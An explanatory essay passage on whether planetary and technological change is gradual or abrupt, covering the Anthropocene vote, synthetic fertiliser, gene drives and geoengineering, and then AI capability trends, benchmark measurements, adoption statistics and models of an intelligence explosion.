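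A quantity that grows exponentially eventually leaves any fixed range, even without a break in the trend. Carbon dioxide never went much above 285 parts per million in the pre-industrial Holocene, and it left that range before the Great Acceleration. If a new state means leaving the Holocene range, the date of the change depends on which quantity we choose.

A system can also leave a range without crossing a threshold into a state that persists. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying ozone, and the World Meteorological Organization expects the ozone layer over most of the globe to return to its 1980 level by the middle of this century. The rise in carbon dioxide is much harder to reverse, because much of what people emit stays in the air for centuries, and extinctions are permanent.

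### From air to bread to rivers

Synthetic fertiliser is the clearest case of one technology that changed both society and a planetary cycle. Plants need nitrogen, but they can't use the nitrogen gas that makes up most of the air. Farmers used to rely on manure, on crops such as clover whose roots host nitrogen-fixing bacteria, and later on imports of bird droppings and Chilean nitrate. In 1909 Fritz Haber showed that nitrogen and hydrogen could combine to form ammonia under high pressure over a catalyst:

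N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Carl Bosch turned this into an industrial process, and the first factory opened in Germany in 1913.

The effect on farming was slow at first, and during the First World War the German factories made explosives instead of fertiliser. In 1950 the world's farmers used only about 4 million tonnes of nitrogen in synthetic fertiliser. By 2010 they used about 100 million tonnes, partly because plant breeders had developed short varieties of wheat and rice that could take large doses of nitrogen without falling over.

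In 2008 Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated that synthetic nitrogen was feeding 48% of the world's population. Synthetic fertiliser removed a limit on how many people the land could feed, but it did not cause population growth by itself, since better medicine and sanitation had reduced deaths. Without it, the 48% would not necessarily all starve, because people could eat less meat, waste less food and return more manure to the fields, but the other 52% might have to make these changes too.

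People now convert more nitrogen into usable forms each year than all natural processes on land do. Erisman and colleagues calculated that farmers used about 100 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen in 2005, while people ate only 17 million tonnes in crops, milk and meat. Much of the rest washes into rivers, where it feeds algae. When the algae die in coastal water, their decay uses up the oxygen and leaves areas where fish cannot live. Soil bacteria also turn some of the uneaten nitrogen into nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas.

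Nitrogen fertiliser moved farming into a new state even though farmers adopted it gradually. Their nitrogen supply, which in the nineteenth century depended on their animals and land, now depends on the price of natural gas, because most fertiliser factories get their hydrogen from it. When gas prices soared in 2022, European producers closed much of their ammonia capacity.

In 2021 Sri Lanka's government banned synthetic fertiliser and pesticides at very short notice, a rare test of whether a country can stop using them. The government had abandoned the ban by the next main rice harvest, which was still more than a third smaller than the previous one. A slower withdrawal would have done less damage, so the episode is better evidence of short-term dependence than of irreversibility.

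### Did farmers change the climate first?

William Ruddiman, a climate scientist, proposed in 2003 that people had been changing the atmosphere for thousands of years. Carbon dioxide rose from about 260 to 280 parts per million between 8,000 years ago and the industrial era, whereas in earlier warm periods it had generally fallen at the same stage. Ruddiman attributed this rise to early farmers clearing forests, and a rise in methane from about 5,000 years ago to flooded rice fields. He estimated that without farming, carbon dioxide would have fallen to about 240 parts per million and ice sheets would have begun to form in north-eastern Canada.

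An obvious objection is that the world had only a few million people when the rise began. Ruddiman replied that early farmers used much more land per person, because they cleared new plots instead of working the same ones intensively. Carbon isotopes offer a more direct test, because their proportions differ between plants and the ocean. In 2009 Joachim Elsig and colleagues measured them in Antarctic ice and concluded that changes on land could account for only a small part of the rise. Steffen and colleagues also think the weight of evidence favours natural causes, and they cite calculations that no new ice age was due.

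If Ruddiman were right, human influence would have begun thousands of years ago, and the "natural" Holocene range would be partly the work of farmers. This would weaken the case that the first human-driven change came in the twentieth century, but the recent changes would be just as large. By his estimate, early farmers added about 40 parts per million of carbon dioxide over several thousand years, and people have added nearly three times as much since 1950.

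### What geologists voted on

Geologists had to decide whether these changes belonged in their official timescale. In 2023, a working group set up in 2009 proposed making the Anthropocene an epoch that began around 1950, with its reference layer in the mud of Crawford Lake in Ontario. The group had good evidence that deposits record a change around that date. *Toward defining the Anthropocene onset using a rapid increase in anthropogenic fingerprints* compared deposits from many parts of the world and found a surge in traces of human activity that began in 1952, give or take three years.

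Such traces can be excellent markers without being important causes. Fallout from nuclear tests gives geologists a precise date worldwide, but it affected the climate much less than coal smoke or fertiliser did.

In March 2024 the responsible subcommission rejected the proposal by 12 votes to 4, with 3 abstentions, according to *The Anthropocene*, an account by the International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS). It lists critics' three main objections. Human effects on the environment began long before 1950, with farming, the colonisation of the Americas and early industry. An epoch shorter than a human lifetime fits badly in a scale whose units last thousands or millions of years. Human effects also began at different times in different places, so no single date can represent their start.

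Some critics preferred to call the Anthropocene an event, an idea that Philip Gibbard and colleagues had set out in detail in 2022. Geologists use this term for changes that may be long and uneven and need no official boundary. For example, the rise of oxygen in the atmosphere began 2.4 billion years ago, took 300 million years, and made complex animal life possible. Calling the Anthropocene an event therefore does not imply that its effects on the planet will be small.

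The University of Vienna's *Statement on the IUGS Anthropocene Decision* reports that members of the working group complained about irregularities in the vote and said that opponents had not answered their scientific case. IUGS confirmed the result anyway. But the Vienna researchers were wrong to fear that the vote denied human effects on the planet, because it was about a unit of time with a fixed lower boundary. IBB-CSIC (2024), a Spanish research institute, notes that the vote rejected one specific proposal and not the concept. A geologist could vote against the epoch while believing that people had pushed the Earth system into a new state, or vote for it only because the layer was easy to recognise.

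### The technosphere

Peter Haff, a geologist at Duke University, argued in 2014 that large-scale technology had become a part of the Earth comparable to the biosphere. His "technosphere" includes power stations, roads, factories, banks and governments, as well as the people who work in them. This system uses energy, mostly from fossil fuels, to keep itself running, just as living things use sunlight to maintain themselves.

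Haff's more controversial claim is that nobody controls the technosphere. He set out several rules to explain why. Most people can't influence large technological systems, but nearly everyone has to do some work that supports them. The systems in turn have to provide conditions in which most people can live and work, or they would stop functioning. For example, even people who choose not to drive can rarely avoid relying on food delivered by lorry.

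Estimates of the technosphere's mass depend heavily on what is included. In 2017 Jan Zalasiewicz and colleagues put it at about 30 trillion tonnes, including farmland and seabed that people had disturbed. In 2020 Emily Elhacham and colleagues counted only manufactured material still in use, such as concrete and metal, and estimated that its mass, about 1.1 trillion tonnes, had just overtaken that of all living things. This crossover is not a threshold, because nothing in particular happens when the two masses are equal.

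Haff's account explains why individuals find it hard to stop using fossil fuels, but it is less convincing about organised groups. Governments, for example, phased out most ozone-destroying chemicals. Haff's supporters could reply that these chemicals were easy to replace and that refrigerators kept working. But they could say something similar after almost any successful reform, unless they specify in advance which parts of the system people cannot change.

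### Ahmed's planetary phase shift

The writer Nafeez Ahmed makes a much stronger claim than Steffen or Haff. He believes that industrial civilisation as a whole is changing phase. He starts from the ecologist C. S. Holling's "adaptive cycle", which describes how a forest grows quickly on open ground, becomes dense and stable, collapses after a shock such as a fire, and then reorganises. *‘Global Phase Shift’ as a New Systems Framework for Collective Intelligence* combines this cycle with the idea of a phase transition from physics.

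In passages that the P2P Foundation reprints in *Five Foundational Sectors of Civilization*, he dates the growth stage from about the fifteenth century, the stable stage from 1945, and the breakdown stage from 2000 to 2020. He says reorganisation is now beginning. As evidence of breakdown, he reports that the energy obtained from fossil fuels for each unit of energy used to extract them peaked around the 1960s and has since fallen by almost half. He cites a projection that the oil industry will use about a quarter of the energy it produces by 2030, and half by 2050. As evidence of reorganisation, he points to the falling costs and rapid spread of solar power, batteries and electric cars. He also regards political polarisation and distrust of institutions as signs that the old ways of governing no longer fit the new technologies.

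Several of these trends are real, and the energy projections are usefully testable. But several technologies can follow S-curves at the same time without amounting to a phase transition. Physicists can specify the temperature and pressure at which water freezes, and the properties that distinguish ice from liquid. Ahmed defines a civilisation's phase as the "total nexus" of its production and the ways people govern it, which includes almost everything, and he gives no measurement for determining which phase we are in. He admits that the organisational half is hard to measure and says that the stages should not be used rigidly.

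Ahmed's theory also leaves the outcome open. In *Civilisation could leap into a new era of superabundance* (2025), an essay for the Club of Rome, he writes that the change could lead to clean abundance or to collapse. Governments abandoning fossil fuels would support his theory, but he also counts attempts to revive the industry as a reaction to its decline. In *The Planetary Phase Shift Framework*, he says that earlier phase shifts were "not clean breaks" and built on older structures. That may well be true, but it makes the boundaries between phases even harder to find.

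Ahmed's dates allow one test of the framework, and they fit it poorly. In Holling's cycle, the stable stage is a period of slower growth, but Ahmed places it between 1945 and the 1970s, when world output was growing faster than ever before and most of the Great Acceleration curves were steepening.

A better test would check whether a relation between measured quantities still holds. Steffen and colleagues found that carbon dioxide rose in step with energy use and world output up to 2010. If industrial civilisation is changing phase, a model fitted to data from that period should increasingly overestimate emissions. This has already happened in some countries. Britain roughly halved its emissions between 1990 and 2022 while its economy grew by almost 80%, though some of the factories that used to supply it are now abroad. But world emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2024.

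### Changing a planet on purpose

People could use some newer technologies to alter the Earth system deliberately and at low cost, whereas nobody invented the steam engine or synthetic ammonia for that purpose. Rabitz calls technologies "transformative" when a little effort can have large effects, and his *Introduction* (2023) presents large-scale biological control and climate engineering as two main cases. Gene drives and solar geoengineering are the best-known examples.

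A gene drive is a piece of DNA that copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so an animal with one copy passes it to nearly all of its offspring instead of half. Suppose the copying always works, animals mate at random and the drive does them no harm. Then only animals with two ordinary copies pass on the ordinary version, so if that version makes up a share *q* of all copies, it makes up *q*² in the next generation. If the drive starts at 1% of copies, *q* starts at 0.99 and falls to 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 0.08, after eight generations. The drive then makes up about 92% of copies. For some mosquitoes, eight generations take less than a year.

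In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London released malaria mosquitoes carrying a gene drive that makes females sterile into cages of ordinary mosquitoes. The drive spread to every mosquito within 7 to 11 generations, and the caged populations died out. It may not work as well in the wild, where populations are larger and more scattered, and mutations may arise that stop the drive from copying itself. But a drive that did work could cross borders without anyone's permission, and people could not simply recall it.

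Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The most studied method is to spray sulphur dioxide from high-flying aircraft to form a thin haze. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 produced a similar haze and cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so. In 2020 Wake Smith estimated that a deliberate programme would cost about $18 billion a year for each degree of warming avoided, less than 0.02% of world output. Many governments could afford that on their own, but it would also affect rainfall in countries that had not agreed to it.

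Spraying sulphur into the atmosphere would break the relation between greenhouse gases and temperature. Forecasters would need to know how much sulphur governments planned to spray, which no climate model needed before. Other relations would stay the same. For example, the oceans would keep becoming more acidic as they absorbed carbon dioxide.

Both technologies count as transformative under Rabitz's ratio because they promise large effects for little effort. Synthetic fertiliser would rank much lower, since making ammonia takes 1 to 2% of the world's energy, yet fertiliser has already changed what billions of people eat and how nitrogen moves around the planet. The effort a technology requires matters more for who can start a change, and how quickly, than for how large the change is. Rabitz also argues that a technology's effects depend on the rules and institutions around it, and solar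 geoengineering is an example. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, so a government could stop at any time. But if emissions had kept rising for decades, most of the warming that the particles had masked would return within a decade or two, and each year of delay would make stopping more dangerous.

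## Has AI progress itself come in jumps?

Engineers can measure a ship's speed or a bomb's weight directly, but researchers have to measure AI models with tests. Every test has a lowest and a highest possible score, and models can go from the lowest to the highest very quickly, which can make progress look abrupt. Missing data made some older technologies look abrupt too, but this is rarely a problem with AI because researchers test models so often.

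### A leap on one test

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments. According to the foundation, people can solve all of them, but the best score by a leading AI model at the time was 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in late July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September. Astra scored 99.9% the same day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test, but that harness used features OpenAI had designed, so only the 62.7% is comparable with the earlier scores.

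Few records of any technology show so steep a rise, but this one still fits a smooth S-curve like the one for lorries. The odds (the score divided by what is left to gain) grew about 86-fold in the four months to July, or threefold a month, and slightly less than threefold a month over the next six weeks. At threefold a month, a score goes from 10% to 90% in four months, whereas lorries took thirty years. Three data points are too few to establish a curve, but they show that a leap in a score is compatible with steady underlying improvement.

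### One scale for many tests

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. It uses a method from educational testing, which in its simplest form assumes that

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *P* is a model's expected score on a test, *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. Statisticians estimate every *C* and *D* together, so they can compare models evaluated on different tests. Suppose *a* is 1.5, and capability starts two units below the test's difficulty and rises by one unit a quarter. Over a year, the score goes from 5% to 18%, 50%, 82% and 95%, although capability grows by the same amount each quarter.

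On Epoch's index, AI progress sped up in 2024 and has been fairly steady since. The best model's score rose from 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4) to 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. It later estimated the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and the rate between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Astra was about 16.

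Makrehchi proposes a "forecastability test" in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), under which AI remains an ordinary technology as long as simple scaling models keep predicting its performance. A forecaster who extended the older trend of about 8 points a year from April 2024 would have been about 17 points too low by September 2026. That equals the full difference between GPT-5 and Astra, so the forecast would have been about a year behind. This is a serious error for anyone planning around a date, but much smaller than the errors a merchant or an economist would have made by trusting the old rules through industrialisation.

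AI Impacts counts an advance as a jump if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. That threshold is almost useless for AI. At 15 points a year, a model would have to gain 150 points at once, more than three times the difference between GPT-4 and Astra. We can only sensibly measure jumps in AI in months of progress.

The best recent candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026. On Anthropic's own version of the index, it scored 5.8 points above the trend line for the company's earlier models. That line rose by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos was about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the same line.

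Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calls Mythos a capability jump but suggests it may be temporary, because leaked information indicated that the model belonged to a new, larger class. If Anthropic just used more computing power than usual, later models might return to the old pace. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* points out that Mythos was close to the trend on Epoch's broader index.

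### A second break inside Anthropic?

Judging by Anthropic's unreleased models, progress has sped up again. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that scores on Anthropic's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research.

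The interval doesn't include the uncertainty from METR's choices in its analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative choices, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. At 1.1 there would hardly be a break. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

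Whether the data show a jump or a break also depends on which models we count. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single step at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but he argues that the whole trend is steeper when internal models are included. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A break at Anthropic would not necessarily mean a break in AI as a whole, since a company that is catching up can improve faster than the frontier does.

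### How long a task can a model complete?

METR's best-known measure has a more natural unit. It times people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. As Witkin describes in *Against the METR graph*, it fits a logistic curve to each model's success rates and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

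where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *h* is the model's *time horizon*. The table uses rounded horizons from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
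| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

The doubling time for AI time horizons depends on the period measured. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put it at about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Horizons grow 3.6-fold in a year at the first rate and 17-fold at the last. If growth had been exponential throughout, the doubling time would have been roughly the same for all three periods.

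In March METR corrected an error that had inflated recent time horizons by up to 25%, and several later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. Epoch's index, which rises 15 points a year, matches that rate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success, so 15 points means three doublings a year. Linear growth in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon.

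The longest horizons are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The last doubling time in the table would be about eight months at the low end and about six weeks at the high end. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model usually fails, but Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers any value above that unreliable with those tasks.

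Success also falls slowly as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, which makes *b* about 0.6. When the curve is this shallow, an error of five percentage points in measured success can move the horizon by about 40%.

Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons with 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In the table, progress was fastest after models had passed 30 minutes,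 so this difference in difficulty does not explain the fastest progress.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities continued to grow exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

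Progress also looks less dramatic in companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its AI agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models. Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, 1/33 the length he would expect from Epoch's index and METR's horizons. He adjusted his figure for badly specified tasks, but that adjustment is too small to explain the gap.

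### Twenty steps

Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes the task about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 95% per step it completes the task 36% of the time, and at 99% about 82%. The improvement from 90% to 99% per step is therefore nine percentage points if each step is scored, but about 70 if only the finished task is scored.

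The same arithmetic can produce exponential growth in time horizons. A model that completes each step with 90% reliability has an even chance of finishing a task of about seven steps, while one with 99% reliability has an even chance at 69 steps. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the longest feasible task about ten times longer, so if the error rate halves every few months, the time horizon doubles over the same period.

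Real errors are not independent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. Models became more likely to make mistakes after they had already made some, though models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this. Opus 4.5's horizons don't fit a constant risk of error per minute either. That would put its horizon at 80% success at about 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 27. Some short tasks must be hard for it for reasons other than length.

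### The dispute over emergent abilities

This arithmetic is central to a dispute that began in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it but smaller ones didn't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They traced the idea to Anderson's *More Is Different*. In one example, GPT-3 got almost no three-digit sums right in versions with fewer than about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), but accuracy rose sharply at that size.

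In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that most of these jumps came from how researchers chose to score the models. A sum, for example, usually counts as right only if every digit is right. When they gave partial credit, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match.

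This criticism explains many of the jumps, but the jumps still matter. A bank, for example, can't use a sum with only three of its four digits correct. A smooth change inside a model may abruptly change what people can do with it, and forecasters can predict the abrupt change only if they know which smooth quantity to track.

Research from 2025 has made the simplest version of each side's position harder to defend. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of small models from different random starting points. On some tasks, each copy either learned the skill or largely failed to, and a greater share of copies learned it in larger models. The probability of success therefore changed smoothly with size, but someone who trained only one model of each size could see a real jump. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*,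 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed earlier data and found that performance on particular tasks followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases.

AI progress can still show a threshold when a test gives partial credit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a graded measure that METR tried later, based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each AI model could spend up to $10,000 on improving an already highly optimised program. Although the scale allowed for tiny gains, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made the program about 1% and 1.5% faster.

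### Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI that matches highly skilled people at most mental work. The plan assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase fairly gradually. If so, developers could test their safety methods on each generation of models and correct mistakes before the next. They would also need to prepare only for abilities that might plausibly appear over the next few increases in scale.

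The paper collects evidence of smooth progress, mostly to support a related assumption that current methods will keep working. A language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as developers add computing power and data, over six orders of magnitude. Average performance across many tests is also fairly predictable from computing power. Giving a finished model more computing time to search for an answer often improves its results steadily too.

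This assumption does not limit how much progress can happen in a year. The paper reports that the computing power of the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, while every eight months better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given result. Together these make inputs grow about 11-fold a year. If developers managed the same increase in a month, that month could bring a year's worth of new capability without violating the assumption. Shah and colleagues consider a runaway feedback loop plausible if AI automates research, and they treat it as acceleration rather than discontinuity.

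The paper also acknowledges how much depends on the assumption. If developers went in a single step from chatbots to AI that made all human work obsolete, they would, according to the paper, very likely have missed some major problem. It claims only that progress "does not appear to be this discontinuous".

The evidence that AI has progressed continuously is weaker for particular abilities than for averages. An average can hide a sudden change in one ability, just as national figures can hide a sudden change in one town. For safety, a single ability such as breaking into computer networks may matter more than the average. The paper's own history of the field includes a threshold. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, overtook older designs at recognising images only when researchers trained it on far more than a million pictures.

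Small neural networks can also change abruptly during training. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described "grokking", in which a network first memorises its examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then quickly learns the general rule. A year later Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that had learned a form of addition, and found that the mechanism for applying the general rule had been forming gradually well before the test scores improved. They could see this only because they already understood the rule, and researchers rarely understand the rules behind a large model's abilities.

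Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of gradualism, cites human evolution as evidence against it. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzees' and broadly similar in structure, yet only humans build rockets. Paul Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technological skill, whereas developers try to make every model as useful as possible and so are less likely to miss a large, easy improvement. His argument fits AI Impacts' finding that jumps were rarer in the qualities people cared about most. It gives less reason to expect gradual progress in abilities that developers do not measure or try to improve.

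## Would advanced AI change society gradually or abruptly?

Even a sudden leap in AI models would change little until people used them. In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor based the best-known argument for gradual change on this point. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it may matter as much as electricity or the car but will probably spread about as gradually as they did.

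In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

1. AI changes society mainly when people use it.
2. Useful products lag behind models, because a model that does well on tests may still be unreliable or awkward at work.
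3. Adoption lags further behind, because organisations have to retrain staff, change procedures and satisfy regulators.
4. Better models do little to shorten these delays.

AI will therefore change society over decades, however fast laboratories develop it. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, says that the speed of change depends on the pace of adoption, not the pace of innovation.

The history of electric motors in factories supports the second and third premises. The fourth is weaker, because a motor could not redesign the factory around itself. A sufficiently capable AI system might learn a firm's procedures from its documents and take instructions by email, as a new employee does, so the firm would have less to reorganise. If this is already happening, adoption should be speeding up as models improve.

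### How fast are people taking up AI?

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they have used AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% had at the end of 2025. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17% to 20% between December and May. By July the share was about 22%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

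If the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, the odds of a firm using it were growing by about 46% a year. On a logistic curve, AI would then go from 10% to 90% of firms in about 12 years. Electricity's share of American factory power would have taken about 32 years to make the same rise at its 1904–1929 rate. But the estimate for AI is sensitive to small errors in these shares. If the true share in July was 20%, AI's rise would take more than 22 years.

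Surveys that count people instead of firms give higher figures. The table uses Allen's figures, except for the second row, which comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper.

| Measure of AI use in the United States, around the end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% |
| The same, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | 32% |
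| Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Workers who use it for work every day | 12% |
| Adults who use it outside work | 50% |
| Workers whose firms use AI, according to a survey of executives | 78% |

The differences arise mainly because most firms are tiny. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half of the workforce. Those large firms are also the most likely to use AI. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* shows that about a fifth of the smallest firms and over a third of the largest used it in August 2026. Executives may also exaggerate, since many are under pressure to show that they are using AI to save money.

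Most firms that have adopted AI use it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of them use it in three or fewer business functions, such as sales. Even among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, only 50–60% use AI at all.

People have taken up AI faster outside work than at work. Between August 2024 and November 2025, use outside work rose from 36% to 50% of adults, while use at work rose from 33% to 41% of workers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). The odds of using AI grew by about 58% a year outside work and 32% at work. Much the same models were available in both settings, so the gap is evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that workplaces hold adoption back.

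There is also no sign yet that better models have made firms adopt AI faster. In the year to September 2025, the share of firms using AI grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%. The odds of a firm using AI grew by about 75%, faster than the 46% a year since. However, the two rates are not strictly comparable, because in November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and started asking about any business function. The reported share in manufacturing rose 159% with the new wording, so joining the two series would show a large jump that may reflect only the changed question.

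The fourth premise has held up so far. The first has an important exception, because some users face few of these delays. An AI company can use a new model in its own research before it has a product, a customer or a regulator's approval. If that research produces better models, which then do more of the research, progress could accelerate long before most firms have changed anything.

### When AI improves AI

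The statistician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity, he reasoned, would also be better at designing machines, so it could start an "intelligence explosion". The argument doesn't require a machine that good at everything, but it does require that

1. AI can do research that improves AI,
2. the improvements raise research output,
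3. they raise it by more than further improvements get harder, and
4. nothing else, such as a shortage of computers for experiments, holds the research back.

The third premise decides whether the feedback sustains itself. A standard way to write it, used by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

Here *A* is the level of AI technology, *R* is research output and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If *R* grows in proportion to A^m, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to A^(λm − β). The growth rate therefore rises if λm is greater than β and falls if λm is smaller.

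Suppose λ and β are both 1, so each doubling of *A* takes twice as much research as the one before. Suppose also that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Each doubling of AI technology multiplies research output by | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 13.3 months | 14.8 months | 16.5 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2.2 | 10.9 months | 9.9 months | 9.0 months |

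In the top row, progress gradually slows. In the bottom row it accelerates, and the doubling times add up to 132 months, so the equation reaches infinity after 11 years. Someone who had seen only two doublings would have to distinguish a doubling time of 13.3 months from one of 10.9, and measures of AI are far less exact than that.

### Faster and faster without a singularity

The bottom row is an example of hyperbolic growth, which also appears in models of the world economy. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) applies the same kind of equation to AI. For example, if capability starts at 1 and always grows at a yearly rate equal to its own square, it becomes infinite after one year.

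Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that equations like this treat improvement as continuous, when developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. He calls the time this takes the *generation time*. With the same numbers but one improvement a year, each year's level is last year's plus its square, so the level goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. This is faster than any exponential, but the level is finite at every date because only a finite number of generations fit into a finite time, however much each improves on the last.

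Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for their total to be finite. Generations of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on shrink too slowly, because their total has no limit, but generations that halve in length each time shrink fast enough. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AIs that do research and keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

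Now suppose that no generation can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and each later one also takes three months. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast, and their speed then grows 16-fold a year.

Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum length for each generation of AI. Some ways of improving AI take seconds, such as rewriting the software around a model, but he expects these to soon stop producing gains if the model itself stays the same. Better training methods take months, and new machines for making chips can take decades. He therefore thinks AI progress could plausibly go through four phases: steady exponential growth at human speed, acceleration as AI shortens each generation, faster exponential growth once generations can't get any shorter, and finally a plateau.

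Ord's result removes the singularity, but change could still be abrupt. People outside the laboratory might find a 16-fold improvement every year as hard to adapt to as an infinite one. Ord warns that if AI made research just ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

### The tasks left to people

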